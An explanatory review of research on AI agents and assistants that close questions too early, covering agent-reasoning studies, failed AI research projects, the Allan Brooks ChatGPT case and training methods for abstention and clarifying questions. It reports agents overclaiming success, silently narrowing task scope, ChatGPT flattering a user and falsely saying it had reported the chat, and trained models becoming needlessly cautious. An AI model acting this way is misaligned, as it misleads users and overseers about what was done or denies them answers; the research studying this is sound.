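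*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of agents' reasoning, covering more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues labeled each step of a run by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested, and in 71% it never changed a belief. The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7% of the records.

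Some of those figures are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to change it. Agents also ignored evidence more often in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks built around a hypothesis (60%), and many results in a routine procedure probably need no response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labeling and was also one of the three models tested. All three are now old, and Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, warn that a weakness measured in one model is evidence about that model on that date, not about its successors.

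Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that changes to the software around a model cannot repair its reasoning. Switching between two common designs accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But neither design was built to make the agent revise its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent completed the full cycle from hypothesis to verdict under a protocol that tied every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. The protocol makes the agent's reasoning easier to inspect, though a recorded change of belief may still be wrong.

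### Giving up after one result

Besides claiming false successes, agents can make the opposite mistake of giving up on an investigation too early. *Agon*, whose agents sometimes dropped an idea after one negative experiment, argues that first experiments almost never work, usually because of a bug.

Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and that 90% of first experiments on right ideas fail because of bugs. A wrong idea always fails. After one negative result, the chance that the idea is right is

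$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

The failure has hardly changed the chance that the idea works, so the agent should look for a bug. If bugs spoiled only 10% of such experiments, the same failure would lower that chance to about 9%, and moving on would be reasonable. An agent that always gives up after one failure treats every first experiment as reliable.

*Agon* also describes a less obvious way of giving up, in which the agent announces after several failures that the project is ready to write up, and a manuscript appears while key experiments are unfinished. In other runs the system made the opposite mistake, reporting that a robot controller was learning because its training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although the robot had never succeeded at the task. *Agon* gives no counts for these failures. It is also inconsistent about early abandonment,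 which one table lists as visible and fixable and another as invisible and unfixable.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in more detail. Each took its central question from an unpublished paper, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with 3,000 US dollars to spend on the model and more for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

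The first agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method showed some basic positive results, and ignored the other two. The second agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh approach it argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and each agent had spent less than half of its budget for the model.

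Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by either agent to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents gave up attractive claims in favor of negative findings. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, until one human reviewer complained that the paper was "dense and heavily hedged". So an agent can express plenty of doubt even though it has stopped investigating.

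Two projects can't show how common this is. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The task required a paper and didn't let the agent report finding nothing, which may have encouraged the negative paper. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and software that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. That agent used up its money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. Making an agent continue doesn't ensure it will choose better experiments.

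They suspect that learning from human text makes agents misjudge time. A person needs days to revise a paper many times, while an agent can do it hundreds of times in a few hours. If they are right, an agent that stops after five hours may be judging by what a person could achieve in that time. This explanation fits the view that models copy their endings from people, but nobody has tested it.

Fei and colleagues' counts let readers compare how often models stopped early with how often they claimed too much. Each model attempted 100 tasks, so the counts are also percentages.

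| Model | Gave up at the first obstacle | Overclaimed | Found a serious flaw and left it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 77 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 86 | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 | 72 | 84 |
| MiniMax M3 | 10 | 81 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 72 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 88 | 60 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 23 | 80 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44 | 69 | 87 |

GPT-5 mini gave up about seven times as often as the two Claude models but overclaimed the least. If a single tendency to finish caused both failures, the model that gave up most often would probably also have overclaimed a lot. Eight models are too few to settle this, and limits on time and tokens may have caused some of the early stops. The first column also counts only runs that gave up when something went wrong. An agent that tried one method, accepted the result and ignored two others would not be counted, so the low numbers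 for the Claude models don't show that they explore thoroughly.

An agent can also cut an investigation short by reducing its scope. *Into the Unknown* uses the term "self-directed scope reduction" for agents running fewer experiments than the task requires, choosing an easier comparison or narrowing the aim without permission. In one run, an agent recognized that its results fell short but reported the limitations instead of changing its method or starting again. A collaborator who didn't compare the report with the original request could easily miss that part of the work was never done.

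### A breakthrough in conversation

The agents in these studies worked mostly alone, whereas Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, worked with ChatGPT in conversation. In May 2025, a question about pi grew into a supposed new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *The New York Times* that the exchange took about 300 hours over three weeks. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept replying that the discovery was real. He stopped believing it after he described the work to Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance that it was true at close to zero.

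Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the transcript. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, an automated classifier labeled more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was special. ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no way to do.

ChatGPT treated an untested idea as established, which was a separate mistake from flattering Brooks. Adler's figures measure the flattery, and accounts of the case often discuss nothing else. ChatGPT could have praised Brooks's curiosity and still said that the mathematics had no proof. It could also have declared the question settled against him, which would have been just as premature without being flattering. The second agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study did something similar when it decided that no detector could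 exist.

The conversation went on for weeks after ChatGPT had accepted the main claim. The O'Reilly programmer's assistant similarly closed every question while always proposing more work. An assistant can therefore settle a question too soon without trying to end the session, so a long conversation is not evidence that it has kept the question open.

Researchers could separate flattery from the push to conclude by giving an assistant the same flawed argument in three versions, presented as the user's own, as the work of a rival the user wants to refute, and with no named author. If the assistant called the argument a breakthrough only when it belonged to the user, flattery would be the better explanation. If it declared the matter settled in all three versions, whether for or against the argument, that would show a push to conclude. Researchers can't separate the two using the Brooks transcript,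 because the idea was always his.

### Discoveries that passed a check

In August 2026 another person without mathematical training, an Anthropic employee, told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture that certain special points of a function all lie on one line. The model did not prove it, as Anthropic stated in its report, but it raised the share of points proven to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%.

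The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 helper agents, whereas the first agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study tried one of three methods. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, reviewers looked for gaps, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Brooks had no such checks for most of his three weeks. He also used a much older model, so checking is not the only difference between the two cases.

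In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that about ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Later that month, mathematicians were still reviewing the report, including whether Lean had checked the intended statement.

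AI can also propose good experiments. In a case from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, GPT-5 Pro explained an unexpected change in immune cells by suggesting that a chemical was interfering with how the cells attach sugars to proteins. It proposed several tests, such as adding the sugar mannose to see whether that restored the process. The researchers called its suggestions "a co-investigator level contribution" and reported that lab experiments supported them. Because the model proposed tests along with its explanation, the investigation continued and the researchers could check the explanation in the lab.

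A check from outside matters because it responds to whether the result is right, while an announcement of success often doesn't. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the factor by which a claim of success multiplies the odds that an idea is right. In *FrontierChallenge* it was 0.901/0.755, or about 1.19. If 1 in 100 ideas of a certain kind is right, a claim of success from an assistant with that ratio would raise the probability that a given idea is right from 1% to about 1.2%. Approval from a checker that accepts every correct proof and 1 in 1,000 wrong ones would raise it to about 91%. Asking the same assistant 50 times doesn't help much, because its answers share the same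 source of error.

Spectacular results therefore don't show that models have stopped announcing success too early. A model could make many false announcements for every true one, and a good check would remove the false ones before anyone read about them. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project in which AI tried 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries. Someone who saw only the flagged solutions couldn't have told which 13 mattered.

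Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own groups of agents, instructing them to make correct and useful progress and not to stop. Over several weeks, the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They write that in their earlier projects, human involvement had mostly made the agents stop and wait. Early stopping may therefore depend heavily on instructions, although the researchers did not run the same agents without the instruction for comparison.

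The same model can perform quite differently when a task comes with its own test. ScientistTwo, a research system from Google, uses Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, as did the agents whose papers were rejected by Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers. It received 107 problems from published machine-learning papers, each with a dataset and a program to score results, and reported improvements on 86. Human reviewers rated a sample of its papers on a par with accepted human ones. The scoring program may explain only part of the contrast, because the tasks and surrounding software also differed and ScientistTwo's developers ran the evaluation. But the scores showed when an attempt had fallen short, which gave the system a reason to try again.

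### What a check has to do

A worthless result can pass even Lean, which checks that a proof follows from its definitions and assumptions but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which 34 of 71 tasks passed Lean because of a shortcut in a definition. In another project, the statement was true only because the class of objects it covered contained nothing but zero. A person or another agent still has to compare the formal statement with the original claim.

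A correct check is also useless if the agent can ignore its result. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study kept rejecting the drafts and found many of the problems that human experts later raised, but the agents could add a caveat and continue. Fei and colleagues propose that the surrounding software should refuse a report until the agent has fixed the flaw it found or withdrawn the claim. They also want checks that the agent does not control, which would rule out a program like the one that counted 41 of 41 experiments. Refusing reports cannot help when an agent never considers a second hypothesis, because the record then contains no alternative to compare.

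People currently do much of this work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output. An assistant that marks which questions are still open would make checking faster, because a collaborator would know where to look. If it presents everything as finished, the collaborator has to either check all of it or trust all of it.

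Many research conversations begin before there are any results to check. No program can check whether the graduate student's idea about frogs is a major insight, and her plan will have no results for months. But she can still test the assistant's claim that restricting the sample to adults settles the question of age. If she measures a few dozen adult frogs from noisy and quiet ponds and finds that the two groups differ in size, the question is open again.

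## Whether training can reduce the push without producing endless questions

Developers who want an assistant to wait longer before answering can change what they reward, and several research groups tried this in 2025 and 2026. Their results also help test explanations for why assistants answer too soon. If a model answers too soon under one reward and waits under another, rewards can control the habit, but this doesn't prove that a reward caused it.

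### Rewarding a model for waiting

*Verifiable Accuracy and Abstention Rewards in Curriculum RL to Alleviate Lost-in-Conversation* (Li, 2025) describes RLAAR, a method that trains models on conversations like those of Laban and colleagues, in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece. In most of the practice conversations, the user eventually reveals everything, and the model earns a point if its last answer is right. The rest stop before the user has revealed everything, and the model earns the point only by writing "Abstain".

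After this training, Qwen3-8B kept an average of 75.1% of its single-message performance across four tasks when requests arrived in pieces, up from 62.6%. It recognized incomplete requests 73.4% of the time on average, up from 33.5%. The training covered only math and programming, but accuracy on piecemeal database queries also rose, from 46.1% to 63.2%.

Li also varied the share of practice conversations that rewarded abstention, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

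| Share of conversations rewarding abstention | Performance kept with piecemeal requests | Incomplete requests recognized |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

In the 0% row, the model earned points only for right final answers and became slightly worse at recognizing that something was missing. But it already missed 77% of incomplete requests before this training, so most of the habit came from earlier. When one conversation in ten rewarded abstention, the model became about four times better at recognizing incomplete requests. In the 50% row, it learned to abstain on almost every request, including ones it could have answered.

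Grading whole conversations can favor questions, as the football example showed, but it could not here because the simulated user reveals the next piece whatever the model writes. The model therefore gains nothing by asking a question.

*Found in Conversation* changes the habit without using a reward. The researchers first fine-tune a model on conversations in which the assistant holds back, or asks for a missing detail, until it has the last piece of information. They then use one copy of the model to train another. The first copy reads all the pieces in a single list, where it does well, while the second reads them over several turns. Training moves the second copy's word probabilities in the final answer toward those of the first.

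After training, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost on math problems when the details came piece by piece. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 71.5 when it got all the details in one list and 44.7 when it got them in pieces, but training raised the second score to 71.7. Learning to hold back answers raised it only to 55.6, about 40% of the improvement. Most of the rest presumably came from learning to use the user's details despite its own earlier replies, although the second stage of training also corrected a tendency to hold back for too long. Answering too early therefore seems to be a substantial part of the problem, but not all of it.

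### The price of caution

A reward for abstention can set how cautious a model is. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options, plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned $r$. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so it pays only when

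$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

| Reward for "I don't know" ($r$) | Answering pays above | "I don't know" replies, Granite 2B | "I don't know" replies, Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never beats guessing at the lowest reward for abstaining, and neither model abstained. At the highest reward, Granite stopped answering, although it had been right on 46.8% of the questions before training. Qwen gave 22.2 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 19.5 fewer right ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the pattern is plausible because more caution removes both right and wrong answers if a model can't tell them apart very well.

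Rewards also failed when a model almost never showed the behavior the researchers wanted. On open-ended math problems, Granite originally wrote "I don't know" in 0.03% of its replies. That left the reward almost nothing to reinforce, and the rate stayed at zero. After fine-tuning on examples that contained "I don't know", followed by reinforcement learning with a different reward, the rate was 39%. Training a model to ask clarifying questions could run into the same problem, since common post-training examples contain few of them.

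Liang and colleagues tried to control needless caution by penalizing their model for saying "I don't know" when a question had an answer. The penalty was up to 1 point, while a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. When a question had no answer, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing.

Suppose the model estimates a 50% chance that a question has an answer, and a 60% chance of finding it if so. Answering earns an average of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points. Without the penalty, abstaining and naming the gap earns an average of 0.5 points, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of 1 point, abstaining earns an average of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points, so the model should answer. The trained models behaved much as this predicts.

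| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Right answers to answerable questions | Needless "I don't know" | "I don't know" to unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Answerable questions only | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the full penalty preserves performance on answerable questions, because the model does better than it did before training. The last row is a fairer comparison, since it shows what similar training achieves without unanswerable questions. Compared with that row, training for caution lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and the model replied "I don't know" to one answerable question in five. The last row also supports the view that right-or-wrong grading discourages abstention, since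 the model there almost stopped saying "I don't know" to either kind of question.

The original model already had part of this ability. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% without any training. The medical safety prompt also reduced premature closure without changing the model.

### Asking early and asking well

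Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but doesn't obtain the missing information. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop and request it. They deleted a sentence containing a necessary number from school math problems. Models without this training often wrote something like "we need to know" and then "let us assume", made up a number and continued. So a model can say that information is missing and still answer, which fits the finding that models often detect missing information without acting on it.

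The model earns more if it pauses earlier. If the base reward is 1, it earns 0.3 points for pausing immediately, 0.15 for pausing after one attempt to solve the problem, and 0.075 after two attempts. A correct final answer adds 0.7 points, while a needless request for information subtracts 2.

After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B detected 90.8% of the gaps, up from 4.6%, and solved 61.6% of the problems, up from 1.8%. The published error rates imply that, in a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, it wrongly flagged only about 3.5% of the complete ones. That is far better than one in five, but a missing number in a school problem is easy to detect. The model also only had to write "insufficient information" in its answer, and the software then supplied the deleted sentence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model would ask a person a good question.

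Earlier methods judge a question by the conversation that follows, as double-turn ratings do. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates several continuations of the conversation after each reply and averages how well they serve the user's goal:

$$\text{value of a reply} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}}\left[R(\text{whole conversation} \mid \text{goal})\right]$$

If the continuations after a five-stage frog plan scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the plan would be worth their average, 0.3. A question whose continuations scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would be worth 0.6, even though it gives the student nothing on its own turn. STaR-GATE (2024) has a model practise conversations that include questions, then trains it on the ones that turned out well, including any pointless questions in them. That may be why STaR-GATE asked too many questions in Jo and colleagues' small test, though CollabLLM often answered too early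 there despite looking ahead.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give each question its own reward. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model to estimate the probability of the right answer with the user's reply and without it:

$$\text{reward for a question} = 0.3 \times \ln\frac{P(\text{right answer with the reply})}{P(\text{right answer without it})}$$

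In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. The question "Could you provide more context?" only leads the user to repeat the request. If the probability stays at 0.2, the reward for that question is zero. If the assistant asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user names the year. If this raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42.

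Another reward teaches the model when to ask a clarifying question. If a request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 points for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking. The researchers removed each reward in turn from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about financial tables.

| Rewards besides the final answer's score | Answer score (0–100) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
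|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Only for what to ask | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Only for when to ask | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model in the last row trained on whole conversations but was rewarded only for the final answer, and it rarely asked questions even when one would have helped. Rewarding only the final answer is therefore not enough to teach a model to ask useful questions, at least when the model starts out never asking, as this one did.

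About 61% of the fully trained model's questions would be needless, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask a clarifying question on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. By the break-even rule, that many needless questions are acceptable only if the questions are very easy to answer. The model asked less often on trivia questions from two other collections, 5.6% and 9.4% of the time.

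### Learning when to close a case

Accident investigations sometimes end without an answer, unlike most medical questions and math problems. For *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) collected 731 cases, including aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and server failures, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 545 of them. The model requests evidence over several turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and states what is missing.

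In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A test after the accident showed a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. Officials concluded that the engine had partly lost power for undetermined reasons. The untrained model treated the weak cylinder as proof of engine failure and presented the question as settled.

Bi and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on example investigations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the decision to close or not. They also removed the evidence behind a conclusion to see whether the model would stop closing the case. For comparison, they removed the same number of other items. The fourth column below shows how many points lower the closure rate was without the key evidence.

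| Model | Closes cases with an official cause | Leaves undetermined cases open | Drop in closures without key evidence | Discusses alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 9B model | 81.2% | 18.7% | 5.8 | 19% |
| After fine-tuning | 44.9% | 93.5% | 26.1 | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 85.4% | 15.9 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 7.2 | 53% |

Fine-tuning made the model too reluctant to close cases. Reinforcement learning largely corrected that, and the model's two success rates then averaged 83.3%. But a rule based only on the type of agency that investigated would reach 83.0%, because some agencies nearly always name a cause and others rarely do. Among cases from the same source, where that rule is no better than chance, the model averaged 74.1%, so it had learned something about the cases themselves.

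The last two columns show that after reinforcement learning, the model's decisions depended less on the key evidence, and it discussed alternative explanations less than half as often. The evidence test covered only 23 cases, so the size of the drop in reliance on evidence is uncertain. Still, the result makes sense because the reward was based only on whether the verdict was correct, not on the reasoning behind it. A user who is still exploring may find the alternatives more useful than the verdict.

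Bi and colleagues also tried to reward the reasoning. They had a language model score conclusions against a checklist, and that score counted toward the reward on every attempt. The trained model's conclusions overstated the evidence less often, but early in training it closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed. Declining to conclude may have been an easy way to score well, since an answer without a conclusion can't overstate anything. When the checklist counted only after a correct decision, the closing rate did not collapse, but the two success rates averaged only 73.0%.

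### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a general risk of such corrections. If a reward model wrongly gives higher scores to several traits, such as length and confident wording, the assistant can still exploit the others when one is penalized.

They demonstrated this with Llama-3.2-3B, an assistant that had already been through post-training. They trained it further with a reward model $R$ and subtracted a penalty for length:

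$$R_{\text{new}} = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 8$, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, in addition to whatever the reward model already deducts for sounding unsure.

As the penalty rose, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the correction a success.

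The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. This supports the idea that length penalties can make assistants commit too firmly. It is also mild evidence against the idea that preference training causes overconfidence, although earlier preference training may already have had its full effect on this model.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a reward model on a fixed set of replies can't show whether a correction worked or moved the problem elsewhere. The same corrected reward model can help one assistant and harm another that starts with different habits. To find out, developers have to train an assistant with the corrected model, or at least use it to choose among an assistant's replies, and then measure features they did not mean to change. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule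 out that the problem had moved. Those works include the subtraction method that Fein and colleagues used on hedges. When Lamparth and colleagues used the version of this method that corrects for length to choose among replies, quality fell with one of five reward models.

A reward for questions could go wrong in the same way, by teaching an assistant to end every reply with a question that changes nothing or to postpone an answer the user needs. The developer might mistake the extra questions for less premature closure. To catch this, the developer would also have to measure how many questions were needless, how long users waited for an answer, and how often the final answer was right.

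### Conversations without an answer key

All the newer methods rely on reference material that the frog conversation lacks. RLAAR and *Found in Conversation* need a complete problem to split, and *Pause or Fabricate?* needs a sentence to delete. CIGAsk needs the right answer and a label marking the request as ambiguous or not. Bi and colleagues need an official finding. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that in many open-ended tasks the missing premises are "subjective goals and trade-offs" rather than one correct fact.

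Training can still carry over to tasks it did not include. Qiu and colleagues' models also improved on general-knowledge and commonsense questions with missing information. But learning to abstain on single questions did not help Liang and colleagues' model manage long investigations. When Bi and colleagues tested it, it ended 44% of investigations without making any decision about closure, compared with 32% for the model it was built from.

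Users who don't know what they want pose another problem. When a simulated user answered a request for information with something like "I don't know", Qiu and colleagues' smallest Qwen2.5 model stopped instead of inventing the number 86.7% of the time after training, up from 62.5%. Stopping is right for a math problem with no solution, but the graduate student would want the assistant to keep thinking with her even if she couldn't say what result would interest her.

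Kim and colleagues' training comes closer to this because it teaches a model to help people discover what they want. But their simulated users have preferences that the assistant can uncover, which still gives the training something to score.

A developer could instead reward exploration, for instance by giving points for each distinct hypothesis in a reply. The assistant might then suggest that frogs call at a higher pitch because of noise, age, water temperature or pond size, but it might also add ten implausible explanations. A judge could filter those out, but Bi and colleagues' checklist shows that a reward from a judge can teach a model to avoid conclusions altogether.

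Rewarding the assistant for correctly judging what is settled seems more promising, because the grader doesn't need to know the final answer. Biologists could label individual claims in practice conversations as settled or open, and the assistant would earn a point for treating each one accordingly. The claim that restricting the sample to adults accounts for age would be labeled open, so the assistant would lose a point for calling it settled. But biologists could not label whether the student wanted a five-stage plan that evening, because only she could say, and she might not know until she had thought about the frogs for longer.
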